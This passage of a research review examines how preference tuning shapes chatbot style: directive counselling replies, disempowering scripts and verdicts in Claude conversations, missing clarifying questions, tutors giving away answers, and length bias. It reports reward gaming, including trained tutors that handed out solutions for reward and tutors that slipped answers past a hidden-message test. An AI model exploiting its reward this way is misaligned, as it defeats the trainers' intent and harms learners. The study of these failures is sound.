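| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation, β = 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Penalising confrontation made Qwen3 less directive. The share of its replies containing phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%. The share containing phrases that concede a point or grant permission, such as "that's okay", rose only from 9.9% to 11.3%, and reply length hardly changed.

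After training, the model also became worse at keeping the subject under discussion. In one exchange, a client said that they don't drink quickly but have five or six beers over an evening. The original model replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model called the client's remark a good point, agreed that what matters is how the drinking happens, and did not pursue the concern.

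The labels did not specify that. In one training pair, the rejected reply tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two and recommends an inpatient programme. The chosen reply asks what feels most important right now. Both replies score 3 for persistence and differ only in attunement. But DPO lowers the probability of the rejected reply as a whole, including the words that kept the focus on the client's drinking. A developer who wanted a gentler counsellor and rejected only the harsh replies would also have made a specification error.

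Lowering the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.5 to 0.3 had no measurable effect, but at 0.05 attunement rose further, to 0.73, and persistence fell further, to 0.26. This is what we would expect if the objective rewards the habit, although the researchers ran the lower settings with only one random seed each.

Qwen2.5 and Llama also lost persistence, with win rates of 0.39 and 0.38. The win rate for persistence was below 0.50 in all nine runs across the three models. The gain in attunement was less reliable. Llama's win rate was 0.55, and Qwen2.5's was 0.51, which is indistinguishable from no gain. Llama also changed differently from Qwen3. Its replies already contained few directive phrases, and the share with reflective phrases ("it sounds like") rose from 54.2% to 66.2%.

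Rejecting capitulation had little or no effect on any of the three models. The researchers attribute this to the models hardly ever capitulating, which left them little to unlearn. The test was weak for two of the models because they capitulated so rarely that there were only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that rejected replies must come from the model itself, because an early version with failures scripted by another model did not change how Qwen3 wrote. But those runs also made a third as many passes through the data as later ones, at half the learning rate, and elsewhere the researchers blame these settings for the same null result. Either the scripted failures or the training settings could explain it.

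### Where the lost persistence came from

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to optimizing against confrontation. As evidence, they point to the version with an added instruction, which gained more attunement than DPO and apparently lost less persistence. The difference in attunement is well beyond chance, but the difference in persistence could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.37 to 0.53 for the instruction and 0.35 to 0.45 for DPO).

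The imitation result complicates the explanation further. Qwen3 trained only to copy the good replies, with no rejected replies, scored 0.35 for persistence, at least as low as the version trained against confrontation, and gained almost no attunement. Something in the good replies may have softened the model, perhaps because the researchers had asked for synthetic examples with at most one gentle open question, and not in every reply. The model trained to reject capitulation is evidence against this, because it saw good replies from the same pool and kept its persistence. But the replies it learned to avoid were ones that abandoned the goal, and avoiding them would have pushed persistence back up.

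The DPO sets differed in their rejected replies, so the experiment shows that the choice of rejected replies changes the style. It is less clear how much of the accompanying damage came from the rejected replies and how much from the examples.

### Whether people hear what the judge hears

All these win rates depend on a language model's judgement, and human coders agreed rather poorly. Three people with two years of counselling training each scored 96 replies without knowing where they came from. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.42 for attunement and 0.13 for persistence. Much of the disagreement about persistence came from one coder, who gave pushy replies high marks for it. The other two coders' agreement on persistence was 0.65.

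In a further 50 head-to-head comparisons, the coders' majority verdict matched the judge's in 76% of decided cases for persistence and 71% for attunement. Real therapy sessions also support the attunement scale. Therapists averaged 1.56 on it in sessions that experts had rated highly and 0.49 in sessions rated poor. Persistence was slightly higher in the poor sessions, at 1.95 against 1.66, so bad human counsellors seem to share the models' failing. When Chen and colleagues had a different model label the training data, the win rates were almost the same, at 0.58 for attunement and 0.41 for persistence.

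That is enough to trust the direction of the changes, though we can trust it more for attunement than for persistence. It is weak evidence about whole sessions, because the judge saw only one reply at a time. For example, conceding a point can be a good tactic if the counsellor returns to it five minutes later.

### Why the models were directive to begin with

The added instruction was a single sentence telling the model to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy while keeping the session's direction open. With this instruction, Qwen3 won 81% of the comparisons on attunement. This is strong evidence that the model is capable of attunement, at least in single replies of up to four sentences.

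Chen and colleagues write that models are confrontational because developers train them to be helpful and assertive, but they did not examine the models before that training. Their experiment shows that preference tuning can reduce a directive habit, which leaves open whether preference tuning created it.

Two studies compared models before and after their developers' tuning, but on other aspects of style. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen were more likely to allow for personal preference after tuning. This seems like the opposite of bossiness, but it does not measure advice. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning on ten essay topics and found that the tuned version used fewer em dashes and less markdown formatting, whereas OpenAI's tuned models used em dashes heavily. Tuning therefore may not push a given habit in the same direction at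 every company.

Comparing models before and after tuning would not isolate the effect of preference tuning either, because Meta's tuned Llama models went through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. A better test would run one model on the 142 counselling contexts after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. If confrontation rose sharply only after preference tuning, the next step would be to check whether the reward model scored confrontational replies higher.

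There is some reason to think that raters might prefer directive advice. *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy* surveyed 470 clients of trainee therapists and found an overall preference for a directive therapist. But the questionnaire treats directiveness broadly. According to *Assessing Patient Preferences*, it covers whether the therapist should lead and structure the therapy or let the client guide it. Someone could want structured sessions and still resent being told to stop drinking. The survey also found no evidence that matching clients with their preferred approach improved outcomes, so a preference may be a poor guide to what helps.

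### Scripts, commands and verdicts in ordinary use

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice do so outside counselling sessions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to disempower the user. The study defines disempowerment as holding less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for this potential, from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

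Directive replies appear mainly in two categories, values and actions. Where values were at stake, Claude most often judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one side of the story. The next most common pattern was prescriptive advice, including orders to leave or block somebody. Where actions were at stake, Claude mostly wrote complete scripts, including some romantic messages with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. It gave direct commands less often than it wrote scripts or made decisions for the user.

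Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases involving actions were much more frequent, at roughly 1 in 113 for moderate cases and 1 in 47 for mild ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

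A conversation counts as severe for actions when the user hands over many decisions. The rating therefore depends on the user's behaviour as well as Claude's wording, so these figures are not rates of directive replies. The rating also records a risk of harm, while signs that a user had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. In one group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard such counts as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to the chatbot to say so.

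### What users approved and what the reward model favoured

Sharma and colleagues then sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer who trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did in an update to GPT-4o, might therefore reward the scripts and verdicts.

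Approval ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted on a script or adopted a verdict that was not their own. This fits the idea that people like directive advice until they act on it. However, the drop partly reflects how the researchers identified these cases, since they counted expressions of regret as one of the signs. People who had acted on false beliefs mostly continued to believe them, and their ratings stayed high.

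To examine training more directly, the researchers used best-of-N sampling. They began with 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to the last message in each, and another Claude model classified which replies supported disempowerment. The researchers then used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large samples.

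The share of winning responses that were disempowering barely changed as the number of samples grew. The reward model was close to neutral, so it is unlikely to have caused the habit and would also do little to prevent it.

Although the reward model is neutral on average, it prefers the more directive reply in some cases. In one example, a user with a report due at five has not eaten, is too tired to think, and begs Claude to decide what to do next. One reply orders the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. In three other published examples, it also scored the more directive reply higher, by 0.40 to 0.69.

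Sharma and colleagues chose those examples to show that such preferences occur, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often they occur. In most of them, the two replies also differ in more than style, unlike those in a paired-rewrite test. In a conversation with a divorcing father, for example, the higher-scoring reply tells him to let his daughter skip her homework tonight, and the other says that she still needs to do it. The reward model may have been scoring the parenting advice rather than the style.

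### Why the ratings and the reward model can disagree

User ratings and reward model scores measure different things, because a reward model compares replies to the same message, while thumbs ratings come from different people in different conversations. Suppose one person has already decided to leave their partner, asks for a message saying so, and is pleased with it. Another can't decide, gets a balanced discussion, and is still miserable afterwards. Their ratings would make scripted messages look more popular even if each person would have rated both kinds of reply the same. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it can't be explained just by relationship questions earning more approval than programming ones. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not resemble those who don't.

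Anthropic also trained the reward model for honesty and harmlessness, not just for what pleased users in the moment. The honesty and harmlessness labels could offset a preference for being told what to do.

The neutral result may hide opposing preferences. The 360 conversations included users seeking confirmation of false beliefs and users asking to be told what to do. A reward model that penalised confirming a delusion and rewarded writing a script could appear neutral overall. Errors in classifying the replies would also make a real preference harder to detect, and the researchers admit that their grader was noisy. It sometimes classified replies differently when they looked alike to the researchers, or when the advice was identical but one version added "but you know best".

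The replies came from the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the test shows which way this reward model would push a model that Anthropic had already tuned, but cannot show how much of the style came from earlier training. Anthropic's training also uses more than a reward model, and Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often generate training data from written specifications of how a model should behave.

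In conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But more users also showed signs of vulnerability, perhaps because they had become more willing to confide or because different people had begun leaving ratings. This comparison over time therefore doesn't establish that the models caused the rise, and the researchers don't attribute it to them.

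### Users who ask to be told

In nearly all the conversations where Claude passed moral judgement, the user had asked for one. Questions such as "Am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" recur throughout the study. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily asked Claude to judge for them and Claude did, so making the model less sycophantic would not be enough.

Motivational interviewing objects to advice that nobody asked for. The hungry user with the report plainly gave permission, and a counsellor who answered only with questions would be tiresome. The grader in the Anthropic study still counted the orders as disempowering. By that standard, advice can be at fault for taking over a decision even when the user wants to hand it over. A developer has to choose between the two standards before deciding whether a reward model that favours the orders is wrong.

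The choice matters most when the reward model gives neither style more reward. A model that gives orders in 70% of such replies before preference tuning would then still give them in about 70% afterwards. The objective would not have created the habit, but it would have failed to correct it. That failure is a specification error if Anthropic meant the reward to favour returning the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues recommend building reward models with empowerment as an explicit aim, but they did so after seeing the results. The aims they report for the existing reward model are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and "helpful" does not specify how to answer someone who says "just decide for me".

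## Giving answers where a question would serve better

A chatbot can also answer too soon when nobody has asked it to make a decision. For example, a user might ask how to get a wine stain out of a jacket without mentioning that the jacket is suede. The model can give instructions at once, or it can ask what the jacket is made of. The question helps only after the user replies, but preference tuning usually scores one response at a time. The suspected specification error is therefore a short horizon, meaning that the reward takes too little of the conversation into account.

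### How a question can lose first and win later

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people who ask about the stain have a cotton jacket and the rest have a suede one. Instructions for the right material are worth 1 to the user, instructions for the wrong material are worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. A model that assumes cotton then gives users an average value of 0.6, while a model that asks before giving instructions gives them 0.9.

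A rater who compares first replies doesn't know what the material is either. The cotton instructions have a 60% chance of being right, so the rater gives them 0.6. The rater gives the clarifying question 0.3 because it is sensible but contains no instructions.

| | Score for the first reply | Value of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give instructions for cotton | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask about the material | 0.3 | 0.9 |

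The gap is 0.3 in both columns but favours opposite replies. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e³, or about 20. If the reference model asks a question half the time, a model tuned on first replies gives immediate instructions 95% of the time, and one tuned on whole conversations asks a question 95% of the time.

Asking isn't always better, even over a longer horizon. If 95% of the jackets were cotton, assuming cotton would be worth 0.95 and asking would still be worth 0.9. Asking is better when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the value lost through the mistake, exceeds the amount by which asking reduces the value. A developer who cares about whole conversations should therefore want a model that asks some of the time.

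### Whether tuned models ask less

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) is the best-known comparison of the same model before and after tuning. It used 100 online conversations in which one crowd worker sought emotional support and another, who had completed a short course, gave it. At each of the supporter's turns, a model wrote its own message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages. The labels included follow-up questions, which ask for more about what the person has said, and clarifying questions, which check what they meant.

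| Writer | Messages with a follow-up question | Messages with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 15.6% | 3.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% |

DPO reduced follow-up questions by 4 points. However, the pretrained model was already more than 12 points below the human supporters, so about three-quarters of the final gap existed before any tuning. Clarifying questions were so rare that the differences between versions of the model may be noise.

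A second model, Mistral 7B, also fell 4 points after DPO, from 20.0% to 16.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the drop in one model is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because a drop also appeared with a different model and a different algorithm, though both models are small and old by current standards.

In the preference data for Mistral, Shaikh and colleagues also found questions less often in the preferred replies (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%). A horizon error would produce this gap, but so would careful raters if many of the questions were pointless. The count included any kind of question, and the two replies in a pair also differed in content.

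Inability to ask questions explains little of the gap. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where they were needed, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate. But its chance-corrected agreement with the human supporters about when to ask them rose only from 0.12 to 0.26. Two professional counsellors who independently wrote the next message reached 0.36 with each other. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been limited in its ability to judge when to ask.

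### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

A stronger test changes how much of the conversation the labels are based on and keeps the rest of the training as similar as possible. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models guess at a user's meaning because raters judge each reply only on the conversation before it. They based their labels on the next exchange instead. They used short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with the answers that different annotators had expected. When the model asked a clarifying question, a simulated user with one of those answers in mind replied, and the model then answered. The label favoured the first reply that led the most users to the answer they expected, and a tie went to the direct answer.

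The researchers used these labels to train models that could either ask or answer. Llama 2 asked a question in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 56% after DPO. The rate rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. The models could therefore learn to ask when the labels credited questions for their results. However, the researchers did not train matching models on single-turn labels, so the study doesn't show that those labels would have suppressed the questions.

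Llama 2 also remained poor at recognising ambiguity. Its decisions to ask or answer matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. It did better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct, with 61.9% against 55.4%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two horizons directly only for models that always ask a question. Each model wrote several candidate questions and was then trained with DPO on a ranking of them. One ranking came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other from the answers that users eventually received. F1, scored here from 0 to 100, compares the set of answers a model gives with the set users expected. Llama 3 scored 31.5 before DPO, 30.9 with Starling's ranking and 36.5 with the ranking by eventual answers, so Starling was a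 poor guide to which questions would help. But the ranking by eventual answers also drew on the datasets' correct answers, which Starling did not have, so the longer horizon may not account for the whole difference.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, isolated the horizon better. They scored each reply *m* by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}\,\mid\, m}\big[\,R^*(\text{history},\, m,\, \text{future})\,\big]$$

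MR stands for multiturn-aware reward, and *R** is a score for a whole conversation. The score adds task success to a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. The expectation averages that score over possible continuations, in which GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

Wu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this reward for writing, programming and mathematics. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5% and the model's text per conversation fell from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. A prompt that encouraged questions had smaller effects, with 12.5% accuracy and 2,900 tokens, and sometimes led the model to ask unnecessary questions. In the writing task, the interactivity rating doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, but that increase alone is weak evidence about horizon because the tuning rewarded interactivity directly.

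Several versions of the reward had the same three components but differed in how far ahead the conversation was simulated. One scored the conversation as soon as the model had replied, and the others added one, two or three simulated turns before scoring. Simulating future turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. Since every version rewarded interactivity, the improvement must have come from the simulated turns, at least for this writing task and these simulated users.

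A developer can also keep single-turn labels, as long as the labeller knows what helps students later and counts it when scoring the current reply. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had GPT-5 write a tutor's reply to a student's mistake and GPT-4.1 write a version that was worse in a specified way, such as giving away the final answer. DPO on such pairs penalises giving away the answer even though no pair contains a later turn.

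### When the conversation's outcome still rewards telling

Tutoring makes the difference between an answer and a useful question easy to measure, because a student can take a test afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on entire tutoring conversations of up to 16 turns. Their system is known as TutorRL. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. After the conversation it tried the same problem again, several times, with everything the tutor had written still in view. The reward was

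$$r = r_{\mathrm{sol}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge rejects the conversation}]$$

where *r*_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if any of several language-model judges found that the tutor had given the answer away or had been unhelpful, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

With λ at 0, the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution rose from 29.3% before training to 89.5% after. Although the horizon covered the whole conversation, the objective still rewarded giving the answer, because the student could then just copy it.

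The penalty reduces the reward for giving away the answer. At λ = 0.5, an answer that the student copies perfectly earns 0.5, so guiding the student earns more only if more than half of the later attempts succeed. At λ = 1.5, the copied answer earns −0.5, which is less than any guided conversation that passes the judges. The tutor gave away the solution in 25.1% of conversations at λ = 0.5 and 5.4% at λ = 1.5. The student's improvement also shrank, from 36.2 percentage points with no penalty to 21.2 at λ = 1.5, presumably in large part because the student copied fewer answers.

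The results for untrained models provide no evidence that models give away answers because they lack ability. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 61.0% of conversations, twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter model, although both were told to tutor.

### An objective that favours neither style

In *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan tried to remove the tutor's incentive to give answers by changing the test. After the conversation, the simulated student attempted a new problem that used the same method. If the tutor had helped with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the test asked for the sum for 34,034. The student could reread its own messages but saw only "(hidden)" in place of each of the tutor's. The old answer, 53, didn't help, and neither did an explanation the student had read without writing any of it down.

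The reward was the student's gain as a share of the possible improvement. If a student solved the new problem in 25% of attempts without tutoring and in 40% after it, the reward would be 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. If the student did worse, the reward was simply the drop in its success rate.

The researchers added two gates, which are pass-or-fail conditions that a language model judges. The first requires the tutor to be factually correct and to address the student's mistakes. The second forbids giving the student the solution. A tutor fails it by stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, laying out every step, or asking a question that does the key step for the student. If a conversation fails either gate, its reward is −0.2, however much the student learned.

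They then retrained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with one element missing at a time and tested each version on 494 problems.

| Training of the tutor | Student's gain on a new problem | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| New problem, hidden messages and gates | +0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% |
| Same problem as in the lesson, with the gates | +0.23 | 47% |

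Removing the gates doubled how often the tutor gave the answer. The simulated student's gains with and without the gates differed by an amount well within the margin of error, so the learning reward could not be used to tell the two tutors apart. The student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the answer or copied it.

Under a KL penalty, equal rewards leave each style as common as it was in the reference model, so they don't remove a habit. Macina and colleagues switched the KL penalty off, but their algorithm, a variant of GRPO, leads to a similar result. Suppose the tutor tells in ten of a group of 16 conversations and guides in six, and all 16 earn 0.24. Every reward equals the average, so training changes nothing. If the gate cuts the reward for the ten telling conversations to −0.2, the average falls to −0.035. Each guided conversation is now 0.275 above the average,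 and training shifts the tutor towards guiding.

An objective that neither rewards nor penalizes a habit is therefore a different cause from one that rewards it, and it needs a different remedy. TutorRL's test rewarded giving answers, so training without a penalty made this far more common. When the objective is neutral, more training gives no pressure to increase or reduce the habit. Removing a reward for the habit is then not enough, and the developer has to penalize the unwanted style or reward the wanted one. The system prompt in this experiment told the tutor never to state the final answer first, but the tutor trained without the gates still gave the solution most of the time.

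Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the solution in 17% of conversations, but 70% of its turns reached the student empty because it had used up its token limit on reasoning. Empty messages can't reveal the solution, so the model's true starting rate is unknown, and the experiment doesn't show that the rate stayed the same after training.

Telling may also have received a slightly higher reward, because the reward discounted gains when the tutor wrote or reasoned at length, and the ungated tutor reasoned less. During development, the researchers also saw tutors state an answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the tutor's words into messages that the student could reread. The comparison used one model size and one random seed. The doubling is too large for the choice of test problems to explain, but repeating the comparison with other seeds would show how much it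 varies between training runs.

How often a model gives away the answer also depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. The untrained Qwen model behind TutorRL gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 study and 93% in the 2026 one, so only rates from the same study can usefully be compared.

The longer horizon was still too short to capture the benefits of one teaching method. When Macina and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter tutor, guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of its moves, and requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%. But requests for students to work independently disappeared. Independent work benefits students over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one.

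### What pretraining may have contributed

Macina and colleagues give two reasons why models answer when they should teach. One is that tuning on single replies penalises questions that only prove useful later in the conversation. The other is that pretraining text consists largely of questions followed by answers. They cite earlier work for both reasons but do not test either.

The Llama figures give the pretraining explanation some support, since most of the shortage of follow-up questions existed before tuning. But they aren't conclusive. A model that has only been pretrained often follows instructions badly, so some of its messages may have lacked questions because it was playing the supporter poorly.

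The habit of answering instead of asking may come from pretraining and persist because the tuning objective neither rewards nor penalizes it. The pretraining explanation conflicts more with the claim that single-turn rewards created the habit. A developer could test this by continuing to pretrain one copy of a model on conversations in which experts ask before they answer, and another copy on ordinary text, then putting both through the same preference tuning. If the two copies ended up asking equally rarely, the preference data would be the stronger influence. If the first copy still asked more, the pretraining text would matter too.

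### Users who only want the answer

Many people who ask a question want an answer, and a model that responds with questions can be infuriating. If, at the end of the conversation, they would still prefer to have had the immediate answer, a reward that favours it is correct. The evidence doesn't suggest that users always prefer one. When Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an anonymous assistant, those who used the model trained to look ahead were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. That result comes from a task in which the assistant needed information that only the user had.

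Students are a harder case, because they may want the answer even when it does them no good. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) cites a study of a classroom assistant that never showed solution code. The students who used it consistently wanted more direct help than was good for them. Pisan also warns that students who are refused too often go back to ordinary chatbots. A reward based on the student's satisfaction at the end of the lesson could therefore favour giving the answer, just as a label based on the first reply does.

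The harm from giving students answers may show only in an exam. Pisan summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students without one, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students instead of giving answers kept the benefit during practice and removed the loss in the exam.

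Evidence from real students is still scarce. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies of language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. TutorRL and *The Assistance Dilemma* both trained tutors against a simulated student, so their results are better evidence of how a reward changes a tutor's behavior than of how the tutor affects real students.

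A developer may also be building a reference tool rather than a tutor. An engineer who looks up a formula ten minutes before a meeting isn't trying to learn it, and a model tuned with the no-handover gate would serve them badly.

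## Long answers

An engineer who needs a formula for a meeting in ten minutes would rather not read four paragraphs about its history. Length is the easiest aspect of style to measure, because researchers only have to count tokens, so they have been able to trace it from the preference labels through the reward model to the tuned model's replies. It is unlikely that models write long answers because they can't write shorter ones, since the models in these studies wrote shorter replies before preference tuning, although a short reply that is also complete is harder to write.

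### From the labels to the replies

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, which comes from technical forums, the answer with more upvotes is the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, and hidden instructions made one less helpful.

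| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among replies to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average reply before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared tuned with untuned replies in the same bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. The tuned replies were so much longer that few bins held both kinds, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share not explained by length was still only 15%. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its replies were already close to the maximum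 length before PPO and could not grow much.

Raters showed a modest preference for length, choosing the longer WebGPT reply 55.7% of the time. If replies came in just two lengths, equally common at the start, tuning on that preference at β = 0.1 would raise the share of longer replies from 50% to 91%. But the reward model relied on length more heavily than the labels suggest. Among replies to the same question, length had a correlation of 0.72 with the model's scores, so it accounts for about half of their variation. The model predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer reply.

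### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what a reply says:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here |*y*| is the reply's length in tokens and *L* is a target, set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls on either side of it. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models compared the resulting replies with those from the supervised fine-tuned model.

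| Win rate against the fine-tuned model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight replies from the fine-tuned model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The simulated raters may have preferred long replies, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight replies gave longer replies than the model trained on the formula did, and they did worse.

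The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains this result. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the reference model, so it incurs a larger penalty than added description does. When they removed the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Some of the extra length may therefore have added useful content, even though the reward did not depend on content.

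### Changing PPO and changing the labels

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop replies from growing longer during PPO. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and removing very long replies each cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. In every setting, though, replies remained longer than before PPO. An explicit length penalty worked only on RLCD. In the other two settings, PPO with the penalty failed to raise the reward at all. Length also still explained about the same share of any reward gain. The researchers concluded that the reward model was mainly at fault, since PPO only optimizes the scores it receives.

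The researchers tested this on Stack by removing preference pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often for each size of length gap. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced replies averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before tuning, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard PPO model's replies 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the labels caused the extra length on Stack, because they changed only the preference pairs.

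Balancing reduced the correlation much less on RLCD, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but left a reward model that was right 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers got a better result on WebGPT by adding pairs in which a reply to the question beat a good reply to a different question. Although these pairs do not target length, they lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, and the tuned replies averaged 139 tokens. The original reward model may have relied on length because it had not learned a better way to predict preferences.

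Training records support the same conclusion. For most pairs, the reward model never came to favour either reply strongly. When it did favour one strongly, it usually chose the longer one, including in most of the cases it got confidently wrong. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have led it to reward length, while it learned little from the rest. That would be a failure to learn from the labels, in addition to any bias in them.

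*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes a more direct correction. Its training data include pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. Reward models trained on this data had less length bias, and language models tuned with them wrote more concisely.

### Length in the DPO formula

DPO uses no separate reward model, but it can lengthen replies as much as methods that use one. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two public datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's replies were about twice as long on average, well beyond what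 was typical of either dataset. Lowering β made them even longer.

The researchers added a cost for each token to the tuning objective and derived a new loss from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\right)\right]$$

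The two terms with β are those of ordinary DPO. The other two multiply each reply's length by α, the cost per token.

Although α|*y_w*| is part of a penalty, it has a plus sign because the expression inside σ predicts which reply the rater chose. If the chosen reply is longer, the length terms already account for part of the choice, so training does less to make that reply more probable. Suppose α is 0.01 and the replies differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the length terms, the weight is 0.27 if the rater chose the longer reply and 0.73 if the rater chose the shorter one.

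The exact solution also changes:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

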